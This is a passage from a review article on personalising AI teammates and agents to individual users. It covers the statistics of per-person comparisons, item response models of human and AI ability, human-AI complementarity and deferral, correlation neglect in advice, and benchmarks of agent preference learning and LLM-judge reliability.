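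To demonstrate a gain, researchers would have to fix a rule for assigning partners and then try it on new people. They could give some people the partner the rule picks for them, others the single agent that works best overall, and others the partner the rule picks for somebody else. Ju and Aral did not test an assignment rule this way. They recommend a follow-up experiment on a few pairings chosen in advance.

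Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that similar personalities generally suit each other. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with an AI assistant. They randomly assigned the assistant's personality, extraverted or introverted, and the side it took. Extraverts and introverts found the extraverted assistant equally competent, but introverts found the introverted one less competent than extraverts did. These are ratings after a short chat, so they don't contradict the finding that extraverted pairs wrote better advertisements.

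Shared opinions mattered more than shared personality. People rated an assistant that took their side as more competent, trustworthy and satisfying. But every assistant took a side, so the experiment had no neutral assistant to serve as the generic arm. It measures only the swap difference between assistants that agreed with the person and assistants that disagreed, and some or all of that difference may come from people's dislike of being contradicted.

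### How much data one person requires

All these results are averages over many people. Showing that an agent suits one particular person takes many rounds with that person. Suppose someone's score varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 4, and they play n rounds with each of two agents. If the rounds are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

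√(4²/n + 4²/n)

The standard error of the observed lead is 2 points after 8 rounds with each agent and 1 point after 32. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an observed lead of 2 points after 8 rounds is compatible with a true difference anywhere from −2 to 6 points.

In the kitchen example, the gain over the balanced agent was exactly 2 points. A researcher who picked whichever agent had done better would choose the wrong one about 16% of the time after 8 rounds with each, and about 2% of the time after 32. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the person would have to play about 63 rounds with each agent, or 126 in all, and would probably get better at the game along the way. Detecting the 6-point swap difference with the same reliability would take only about 7 rounds with each. Showing that the wrong partner hurts someone is therefore much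 easier than showing that a personal partner beats a good generic one.

Pooling results across people gives a more precise estimate of the average difference. If 50 people each play 8 rounds with each agent, the standard error of that average is about 0.3 points, or somewhat more if the true difference varies between people. Such a study could show that personalised agents do better on average but still leave it unclear whether any given participant benefits.

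Agents that learn during use add another source of chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines HeartSteps, a trial in which an algorithm decided five times a day whether to send each user a suggestion to be active. The algorithm chose partly at random, but was more likely to pick the option it estimated to be more useful. For one of the 91 users, its estimates favoured sending suggestions from almost the start of the trial onwards, which looks as if it had learned what worked for that person.

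But the algorithm's random choices affect the data it learns from, so chance alone can produce the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues propose running the same algorithm in many simulated trials, with users for whom the pattern has no real basis, and counting how often an equally striking pattern appears. If it appears often, the real user's pattern is not good evidence that the algorithm has adapted to that user.

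## Adapting to what a person does well and badly

An AI teammate can adapt to a person's abilities by taking on what that person does badly and leaving them the rest. To do so, it must estimate what the person can do. Their success rate so far is a poor estimate because it also depends on how hard their tasks were.

### Estimating ability

Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

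P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 1 point higher, and 88% when it is 2 points higher. Suppose Ana gets half of a set of hard questions right (difficulty b = 2) and Ben gets 73% of a set of easy ones right (b = 0). Ana's ability is 2 and Ben's is 1, although Ben got a larger share right. Researchers don't know the difficulties in advance, so they look for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit everyone's answers. For this to work, different people have to answer some of the same questions.

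The same model can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

where p is the chance of a correct answer and the left-hand side is known as the log-odds. Ana's log-odds are 1 point higher than Ben's on every question, whatever its difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, counts this kind of independence from the choice of questions among the reasons for the model's special status in measurement. But it also means that whoever is better at one question is better at all of them. The Rasch model can't describe two people with different strengths, and these are the people whom an adaptive teammate could most usefully treat differently. Researchers can instead give each person a separate ability for each kind of task, but they then need more answers from everyone.

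Item response models are now also a common way to rank AI systems. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that data from AI benchmarks often differs from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. This matters for any study that puts people and AI systems on the same scale.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Someone who solves problems well alone may not be equally good at solving them with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended the item response model to separate the two abilities. They analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A simplified version of their model is

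alone: log-odds = θ − b

with an AI: log-odds = κ + a − b

where θ is the person's ability alone, κ is the same person's ability with an AI, and a is the ability of the AI.

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, compared with working alone. They call this improvement "synergy", but it doesn't show that the pair did better than the AI would have done alone.

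Riedl and Rosas (2026) give the main evidence that the two abilities differ in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They compare models by expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts answers it was not fitted to. The comparison favoured two distinct abilities by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2. The abilities may still be related, since the people who were best alone also did best overall with an AI.

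People with lower ability gained the most from the AI. Some of this would happen even if the AI raised everyone's log-odds of answering correctly by the same amount. An increase of 1.5 takes someone from 30% correct to 66%, but takes someone who starts at 80% only to 95%. An AI can therefore reduce the differences between people's scores without adapting to anyone.

Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, distinguished the people who were good at working with an AI. It predicted how well people performed with an AI but not how well they performed alone, so it is unlikely that the measure simply picked out clever or diligent people. Riedl and Weidmann also found that a person's perspective-taking varied from moment to moment and that this variation affected the quality of the AI's responses. Similar skills seem to matter in human teams. Westby and Riedl (2022), in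 *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, estimated theory of mind from the chat messages of 145 people in 29 teams, and their measure predicted how well both individuals and teams performed.

Riedl and Rosas also make a stronger claim, that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero get no benefit from the AI. The estimated benefit for these people is −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. The upper end is nearly as large as 0.80, the average improvement people showed on questions the AI could not solve alone, so a sizeable benefit is still possible.

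People can't have achieved that improvement on questions too hard for the AI by copying its answers. Part of it may come from taking a second look at a question they had already tried. But the people who improved most on these questions also tended to improve most on questions the AI could solve (correlation 0.80), which suggests a general skill in using the AI.

All of this concerns how well the person adapts to the AI. Riedl and Rosas describe a system in which only the human adapts, and they note that data with a single AI partner can't reveal effects specific to a particular pairing. A high κ could reflect skill with any AI or a good fit with this one. Telling these apart would require each person to work with several AIs. Even so, κ is useful to an adaptive system, because two people who perform equally well alone may need different amounts of help to benefit from the AI.

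*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 test questions into conversations between people and the same two AI models. The AI's accuracy when it answered the questions alone also failed to predict the accuracy of people who used it.

### Dividing the work

Suppose a job has equal numbers of two types of question, A and B. Person P is right 90% of the time on type A and 60% on type B. Person Q is right 60% of the time on type A and 90% on type B. The AI is right 75% of the time on both. All three have the same overall accuracy, 75%.

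| Who answers | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers everything | 75% | 75% |
| The AI answers everything | 75% | 75% |
| Person answers A, AI answers B | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| AI answers A, person answers B | 67.5% | 82.5% |

Giving type A to the person raises the score by 7.5 points for P and lowers it by the same amount for Q. If P and Q are equally common, any fixed division of labour averages 75%. A system that divides the work to suit each person averages 82.5%, so the gain from adaptation, as defined earlier, is 7.5 points. As in the kitchen example, the gain shrinks when one kind of person is more common. If four people in five are like P, it is only 3 points.

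The system has to learn who is like P and who is like Q. A simple method is to give each person ten questions of each type and let them handle any type on which they get at least eight right, since that beats the AI's 75%. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting eight or more, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of getting fewer than eight. Ten questions per type would sort most people correctly, but far from all, even with strengths this pronounced. The test questions of each type would also need to be as hard as those in the job itself, and item response models can help with this. An agent can also probe a partner's abilities during the work, as the Overcooked agent did when it picked up an ingredient and waited to see whether its partner could use it.

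### When a team beats both its members

The division of labour that suits P achieves complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Actual teams usually fall short of this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies and found that, on average, human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. The director of the research centre behind the study called this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. A later reanalysis attributes part of the shortfall to experiments that gave people little chance to learn from feedback.

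An average over studies doesn't tell us whether a particular person should work with an AI. To find out, we would have to compare the team's results with those of the person alone and the AI alone, whichever are better. That comparison is biased against the team when there is little data, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If a person and an AI are both right 75% of the time in the long run and each answers 20 questions, the higher of their two scores will average about 80%, so a team that is also right 75% of the time would seem to do worse than one of them alone.

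The example of P and Q shows why overall accuracy can't be used to decide how to divide the work, since everyone in it has the same overall accuracy. Giving each question to whoever is more confident can also fail. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions, assuming that both parties are calibrated, which means that when they give a probability of 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for combining their two probabilities into one answer will do worse in some situations than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

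Following the more confident party can go wrong. In a small example, a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability of disease in 24 scans.

| Number of scans | One party's estimate | The other's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 30% | Disease |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 14 | 0% | 30% | Healthy |

In each row, the doctor gives the first estimate for half of the scans and the AI gives it for the other half. Both are calibrated. For example, three of the five scans to which the doctor gives 60% show disease, as do three of the ten to which the doctor gives 30%. Each party is wrong about five scans, for an accuracy of 79%. On each of the six diseased scans, the party who says 30% is further from 50% and therefore more confident, so the rule wrongly picks "healthy". Its accuracy is 75%, lower than either party's.

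Someone who had seen the whole table would know that 60% from one party and 30% from the other always means disease, and would get every scan right. Neither party can work this out from their own record, because it depends on how the two sets of estimates go together. Peng and colleagues therefore conclude that a guarantee of success needs some further condition, such as independent errors or data on the person and the AI together.

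The theorem has one exception. Following a calibrated party is always safe when that party is completely certain. A team could let one party decide everything and let the other overrule only obvious mistakes. But a person or an AI can rarely justify complete certainty, and the exception doesn't cover someone who is only 95% sure.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give conditions for complementarity in terms of disagreements. Suppose the person makes the final decision and keeps any answer on which both parties agree. Then

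team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI − share where the person wrongly overrules it

team accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly gives way − share where the person wrongly gives way

The team beats both members only if both differences are positive. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the second difference is positive whenever the first is. The team then beats both members if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI, and not otherwise.

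Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven sets of medical data in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The teams achieved complementarity in three. In a study of knee scans, when the AI disagreed with them, radiologists rightly kept their own answer 202 times and wrongly kept it 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% alone and 80% for the AI. In a study of bowel endoscopy, doctors rightly kept their answer 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% alone and 73% for the AI.

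The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four of the studies that failed, and slightly less accurate in all three that succeeded. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, that a stronger AI is wrong less often when it and a clinician disagree, so there are fewer good opportunities to overrule it. The radiologists overruled the AI hundreds of times, so they were hardly discouraged.

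These counts pool all the clinicians in each study. Calculating them separately for each clinician would be more useful to an adaptive system. If a clinician is usually right to overrule the AI, a hospital could let them do so freely, and it could ask the others to get a second opinion first.

### Learning to defer to a particular expert

A system that learns to defer decides, case by case, whether to answer or to pass the case to a person. Campagner and colleagues credit early work on this approach to David Madras and co-workers. If mistakes are equally costly, the ideal rule is to pass on case x whenever

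P(person is right, given x) > P(AI is right, given x)

Developers can estimate how accurate the person and the AI each are from past cases for which they have the person's answer, the AI's answer and the truth. Confidence alone doesn't provide this joint data. The problem is still hard with this data, because Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general.

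Pooling answers from different people can hide their individual strengths. Suppose a developer trains the system on pooled answers from equal numbers of people like P and people like Q. On average, these people are right 75% of the time on both types of question, the same as the AI, so the data give the system no basis for passing on one type more than the other. It therefore misses the 7.5 points available from adapting. A system can exploit individual strengths only if its data show who gave each answer and include enough answers from each person, or from people known to resemble them.

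Deferral also limits what the system can learn about P once it is in use, because it gets P's answers only on the cases it passes to P. If P gets better at type B, the system will have no evidence of this unless it occasionally passes P a type B question on which its own answer is predicted to be better.

Routing treats each question as separate. In a continuing task, an agent also has to choose actions that its partner can follow up. For example, a chess program and a person might take turns choosing moves for the same side. A risky move wins 90% of the time if the person then finds a difficult continuation, and 20% of the time otherwise. A safe move wins 65% of the time whatever the person does next. The risky move wins about 87% of games with an expert who finds the continuation 95% of the time, but only 41% with a beginner who finds it 30% of the time. The program should therefore play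 the risky move with the expert and the safe one with the beginner. A program that always plays what would work best with a copy of itself makes the same mistake as the Overcooked agents that acted as if their partner were ideal.

### Agreeing where people are strong or correcting where they are weak

An AI that only gives advice can't decide who handles each task, because the person chooses whether to listen. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that this creates a conflict. The AI is most useful where the person is weak, but people judge an adviser partly by whether it agrees with them on questions where they feel sure, and they may ignore one that doesn't.

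In this model, people follow their own judgement whenever they are confident. Otherwise they take the AI's advice with probability r, the rate at which the AI agrees with them on the questions where they are confident. Agreement on those questions therefore affects answers only by making people more likely to take the AI's advice on the rest.

Suppose a person is confident about half of the questions and gets 90% of them right, but finds the other half hard and gets only 40% of those right. The first adviser is right on 80% of the hard questions but agrees with only half of the person's confident answers, so the person takes its advice half the time and gets 60% of the hard questions right (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%). The second adviser is right on only half of the hard questions but agrees with 90% of the confident answers, so the person takes its advice 90% of the time and gets 49% of the hard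 questions right. With an adviser that was right on 80% of the hard questions and agreed with 90% of the confident answers, the person would get 76% of the hard questions right.

Amin and colleagues prove that a single model of a given kind can't in general be the best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. They propose training one model for each purpose and showing the advice of whichever is more confident. They tested this on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which people often confuse. They simulated human decisions using 4,644 labels that people gave in a pilot study. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without advice.

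| Adviser | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained to agree with people made them less accurate than they were without advice, because they came to trust it and it then gave them bad advice about dogs. The model trained to correct people was no more accurate by itself, but it raised their accuracy by almost 5 points. An adviser's accuracy alone is evidently a poor measure of how much it helps a person.

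With the switching system, the team reached 75.1%, but the AI alone reached 82.6%, so the person would have done better to accept all of its advice. The team therefore failed the usual standard for complementarity, which is that a team should beat both of its members. The teams with the single model trained for team accuracy and with the model trained to correct both met that standard. The switching system also had two networks, while each of the other models had one. Amin and colleagues stopped training each network when it reached about 65%, to leave room for a human contribution, and the combined system far exceeded that level. A single network with more training might have done as well.

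The experiment also can't show that agreement earns trust, because the simulation assumes it. Amin and colleagues cite earlier human studies to support this assumption, but it is a simplification to assume that people listen exactly as often as the AI agrees with them.

The system also doesn't adapt to individuals. Amin and colleagues trained both models using estimates of how confident people in general would be, and the system switches between them without any information about the person it is advising. A dog breeder would be confident about the breeds and might resent the corrections that help everyone else. To adapt to the breeder, the system would need data on where the breeder is confident and whether that confidence is justified. Amin and colleagues' analysis suggests that people who are confident on half of the cases would benefit most. Their lower bound on the gain from using two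 models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases on which the person is confident, so it is almost two-thirds lower for someone who is confident on 90% of cases than for someone who is confident on half.

### Advice that repeats what the person knows

Even a trusted and accurate adviser may tell a particular person little they don't already know. Suppose a radiologist has two pieces of evidence about a possible fracture. A shadow on the X-ray counts +3 in log-odds for a fracture, and the patient's painless movement counts −4. The total is −1, a probability of 27%, and she rightly decides that there is probably no fracture. An AI given only the X-ray outputs +3. If she adds this to her total as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice and gets +2, a probability of 88%.

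Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used it to explain why withholding a weak AI's advice can be better than showing it. In a study from MIT published in November 2026, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, developed the idea further and tested it on data. In their model, a person who completely neglects the overlap decides by the sign of

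own evidence + β × AI's evidence

where β is the person's trust in the AI. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and it was 1 in the X-ray example. Advice can make such a person less accurate only if

λ > 1 − β/2

and only if the AI is weak enough compared with the person. With full trust (β = 1), more than half of the AI's evidence has to be old news. With less trust the overlap has to be greater, so a degree of distrust protects people from counting evidence twice. The drawback is that they also make less use of an AI that does have something new to offer.

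In the model, a better AI can make the team worse, but only over a limited range. With full trust and an overlap of 90%, the person's accuracy falls as the AI's capability rises to about 29% of the person's own, and then climbs again. Once the AI's capability passes 80% of the person's, the person does better with the AI than without it. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the study, omits this limit when it says that performance suffers more if the AI is more capable.

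The possible harm is also small. The formulas imply that advice can lower accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points for someone with full trust who completely neglects the overlap. Only a person who trusts the AI's evidence more than their own would lose much more than that.

The data suggest that people give an AI's evidence too little weight. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people in the ChatBench study, who answered each question before and after seeing the AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out the possibility that they completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. That overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. When people give the AI so little weight, double counting could do harm only if the overlap were above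 86%.

GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and people who used it were right 85.1% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's whenever they disagreed, using the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than people were. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read and judge Llama's reasoning, while the rule used only the confidence and accuracy figures.

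Overlap is a promising target for adaptation because it depends on the person as well as the AI. A textbook explanation may be new to a student but redundant for a teacher, even if the AI is equally accurate with both. Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack, which could raise a team's accuracy without making the AI more accurate. However, they estimated trust only for the whole group, and overlap only by AI model and by subject (about 20% in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning). A system that adapts to individuals would need both estimates for each person, and the ChatBench sample has an average of seven pairs of answers per person, which is far too few.

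## Adapting to how a person wants to work

Two people with the same abilities may want to work differently. One wants to approve every step, while the other wants to hear only when the job is finished. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference explicit if the person states it and implicit if the agent has to infer it from behaviour or context. Researchers test whether a language-model agent can learn such preferences, remember them and act on them. They mostly use simulated users because having each agent learn from a live person over a long period is expensive and hard to reproduce (*AdaptArena*, 2026).

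### MultiSessionCollab step by step

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent learns a user's preferences over 20 problem-solving sessions. The user is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, with an invented persona and three preferences that the researchers pick at random from a list of about 20. The list includes replies of at most three sentences, a friendly tone, a blunt tone, several approaches with the trade-offs of each, and one small step at a time with a pause for confirmation.

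In each session, the simulated user has a problem in mathematics, logic, medicine or another academic subject. Only the user can see the problem, so the agent has to ask about it. The user keeps a draft answer, which starts as "I don't know" and which the agent never sees. Once the agent has understood the problem, the user checks every reply against the three preferences, which are labelled "NON-NEGOTIABLE" in the prompt. If a reply breaks one of them, the user only asks for a correction, ignoring any questions and leaving the draft unchanged even if the reply contained the right answer. The session ends when the user is satisfied with the draft, or after ten messages from each side.

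Suppose a user wants bullet points, but the agent gives a correct solution in a paragraph. The user asks for bullet points without using any of it. The agent resends the same solution as a list, and the user updates the draft. The mismatch has wasted one exchange out of ten, and it will waste another in every later session unless the agent remembers the preference.

After each session, an agent with memory reviews the conversation and rewrites its notes on the user, recording what the user asked it to change and what satisfied them. It gets these notes at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant ones before each reply. After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, about 1% of the length of the conversations.

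Mehri and colleagues measure how often the final draft is correct, how often the user had to correct the agent's manner, and how many messages the session took. Each agent works with 100 users on five sets of problems, which makes 10,000 sessions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent too, the averages over the five sets were:

| Setting | Correct answers | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
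|---|---|---|---|
| User has no preferences | 62.3% | – | 12.4 |
| User has preferences, agent has no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| User has preferences, agent has memory | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| User has preferences, agent knows them from the start | 46.3% | 1.61 | 14.2 |

Memory reduced the user's corrections by about one per session and raised accuracy by 4.6 points. Corrections fell fastest over the first five sessions. The benefit depended on the quality of the notes. Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model, did slightly worse with memory (35.2%) than without it (36.2%). After Mehri and colleagues trained it to write better notes, its accuracy rose to 39.6%. Mem0, a general-purpose memory system that tended to store facts about the problems instead of the user's wishes, added only 1.5 points to Llama's accuracy.

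The largest effect in the table is the 20-point fall in accuracy when the user has preferences. Telling the agent the preferences in advance recovered less than a quarter of the loss. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 80% to 46% and recovered to 51%. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the agent struggles to explain things within the user's constraints, or that the user struggles to learn from replies that break them. But the rules of the simulation must account for some of the loss, because the user discards correct information until the agent presents it in the preferred form, and a user who wants one small step at a time may run out of messages. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often learn from a reply they dislike, and say that they chose the strict rule to isolate preference-following. Researchers could measure the effect of this rule by having the user also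 keep a second draft, updated from every reply regardless of its form, and grading both.

The experiment also has no arm in which the agent receives another user's notes. The simulated user objects only when a reply breaks one of its three preferences. An agent that gave everyone headings, numbered steps, an example and a one-line summary would therefore satisfy many users and annoy mainly those who wanted brevity. It might achieve part of the gain from memory without learning about individual users.

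### Preferences that emerge or change during a task

In MultiSessionCollab, users know what they want from the start and never change their minds. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on online shopping and travel booking with simulated users whose preferences are less settled. Some preferences are firm but unmentioned, such as a shoe size, and the agent has to ask about them. Others are flexible, so an agent that misses one still gets partial credit. Some are impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. The rest are triggered, meaning the user forms them only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a traveller may realise she needs checked luggage only when she sees a fare that includes it.

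Of the five models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. With the standard prompt, it satisfied every one of the user's preferences in 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the trips. Its average scores for each kind of preference, out of 1, were:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible | 0.82 | 0.61 |
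| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, but in travel, impossible ones were about as hard. Agents often failed because they said too little to the user. GPT-4.1, for example, sent a median of one message per task. A second prompt, which made the agent decide at every step whether to consult the user, barely helped the stronger models, and it made Llama-3.1-70B ask so many questions that the share of trips it finished booking fell from 96% to 23%. Questions alone can't reveal a triggered preference, because the user doesn't have it until the agent shows them what is available.

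Agents lost some points because the simulated user did not always reveal preferences when it should have. When an agent mentioned the relevant feature, the simulated user revealed the triggered preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. These failures are too few to explain a score of 0.23, but they matter more for the travel scores. Some preferences are also hard to believe. For example, one simulated buyer of protein powder wants a package of exactly 19 servings, but only if the agent mentions that size.

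If the agent never mentions the feature that would trigger a preference, the user never forms that preference and has nothing to complain about, but the agent still loses the point. The score therefore measures how well the result suits what the user would have wanted with more information, which is a more demanding standard than doing what the user asked.

### Preferences shown only through behaviour

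People often reveal what they want without saying it, for instance by repeatedly shortening an assistant's drafts. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBA-Bench, a benchmark built around such evidence. It contains 6,962 tasks for 400 invented people. Each person has a long record of past conversations, in which only about one turn in 100 bears on the task. In the paper's opening example, a user who likes spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth removed and asks the agent to order dinner. The agent should order something soft, but it could still order the spicy meal even if it can correctly answer a question about the tooth.

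Song and colleagues found that all the models they compared did better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at carrying out tasks in line with them. A test that only checks an agent's memory will therefore overestimate how well the agent adapts. Scores also fell as the number of preferences in a task grew, and preferences that had changed over time were harder to satisfy than stable ones. For example, one user had switched from three meals a day to four, but both agents in that comparison still planned three.

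The score is the share of hidden requirements that the agent's text or order satisfies. GPT-5.1 scored 69 out of 100 with a simple search of the user's record. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67 with the simple search and 82 with Song and colleagues' agent, which searches the record in several ways and makes a plan from what it finds before acting.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) proposes to locate such failures by testing three stages separately: learning a preference, selecting the setting that fits the current context, and carrying it out. This would distinguish an agent that never detected the change to four meals from one that detected it but wrote the wrong plan.

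### Long interactions that call for initiative

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows 56 simulated users through sequences of at least ten tasks each, such as ordering a delivery or booking travel. Between tasks, the agent receives new conversations and records of browsing, orders and reviews, some of them irrelevant or misleading. The users' preferences appear, disappear or change along the way.

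Some tasks also require initiative, because the right choice depends on a fact that is in neither the request nor the user's history. Suppose a user likes soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, and asks the agent to order lunch. The agent has to know this preference, notice that it doesn't know the temperature, and look it up or ask.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see the whole history. Each agent tried every task four times, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded all four times on only 34% of the tasks. Tasks that called for initiative were much harder. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 27% on these tasks, compared with 46% on the others, and DeepSeek's models averaged 28%, compared with 44%. When a fact was missing, agents tended to go ahead without it.

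Replacing the full history with the agent's own notes helped about half of the model configurations, mostly weaker ones, but made all six of the best ones worse. Even giving agents the user's true preferences raised the average to only 51% for Claude and 53% for DeepSeek. As in MultiSessionCollab, much of the difficulty is in acting on preferences the agent already knows. Agents often picked the most popular or highest-rated option instead of the one that suited the user.

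An agent can also show initiative by asking about something that will matter later. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) gives each synthetic user 27 hidden attributes and 20 future tasks, and tests whether the agent asks about preferences it will need for those tasks. It is hard to set a realistic penalty for asking, though, because a simulated user doesn't get bored of answering questions.

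None of the models tested in these benchmarks is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the scores are a better guide to which kinds of preference are difficult than to how well current agents handle them.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Tests with simulated users may understate the value of adaptation, because simulated users are more alike than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong.

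*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, about twice the benefit of memory in MultiSessionCollab. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. This is a serious problem for measuring adaptation to individuals, because the size of the error depends on the person.

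MultiSessionCollab departs from human behaviour in the opposite direction. Its simulated users complain plainly every time the agent violates a preference, while a real person might let an overlong reply pass, or complain about it one day and not the next. With less feedback, the agent would probably learn more slowly. A real person might also stop caring about a preference once it got in the way.

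Mehri and colleagues tested their agent on 19 volunteers from a university, most of whom were students or software engineers. Each volunteer completed three sessions in which the agent had memory and three in which it didn't, first on programming alone and then on a mixture of writing, mathematics and programming. By the third session, the median programming conversation took 6 messages with memory and 10 without. Average satisfaction on a 5-point scale was 3.9 with memory and 2.6 without. In the first session, when the agent had nothing to remember, average satisfaction was 3.4 with memory and 3.8 without.

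These results show that people dislike repeating themselves to an agent that forgets. They are weaker evidence about whether the agent suited the volunteers, because the researchers assigned the preferences and told the volunteers to make sure the agent followed them. A volunteer who doesn't care about pseudocode will still be annoyed at having to request it three times. Volunteers could add preferences of their own, but the researchers don't report separate results for these, or whether memory improved the volunteers' solutions. Some volunteers said that relying on the agent's memory worked less well than restating their preferences, and that the agent felt less personal when the kind of task changed.

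### When a model is the judge

A language model often judges whether the agent has satisfied the user, and the score can depend on which model is the judge. Song and colleagues had three models grade the same outputs on IBA-Bench. GPT-5.1 scored 60 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, 71 with Qwen3-30B and 77 with Qwen3-4B. The choice of judge could also reverse a ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that was itself running on DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 point above GPT-5.1, while Qwen3-30B scored Claude Code 9 points below GPT-5.1. All three judges gave Song and colleagues' agent a higher score than the models with the simple search, so that result is more reliable.

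Sometimes one model fills two roles. In VitaBench 2.0, GPT-4.1 plays the user and also grades the agent, so a misunderstanding of the user's wishes could affect both the conversation and the grade. In ACCORD, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the shopping purchases, including its own. It led the next-best model by about 0.05 in shopping, but by less than 0.01 in travel, where a program checks the bookings against fixed rules. The larger lead in shopping could come from bias towards its own purchases or from a real difference in skill at the two tasks.

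*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on preferences about the interaction itself, such as how often the agent should ask for confirmation. Each of the four tested models graded all the conversations. Agents that saw an earlier conversation with the user, and were told to infer the user's preferences from it, scored 7.6% higher on seven aspects of user experience than agents with neither. The researchers also examined the judges more closely than most studies do. A single judge was unreliable, with agreement between 0.49 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average of all four was much more reliable, at about 0.8.

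Agreement among models doesn't show that they judge as people do. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.52 to 0.78, depending on the aspect. That is encouraging, but 20 conversations is a small sample, and the volunteers rated exchanges with a simulated user rather than their own experience. The models' ratings of the seven aspects were also so closely correlated with each other that they may largely reflect one overall impression.

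### What people say, what they choose and what helps them

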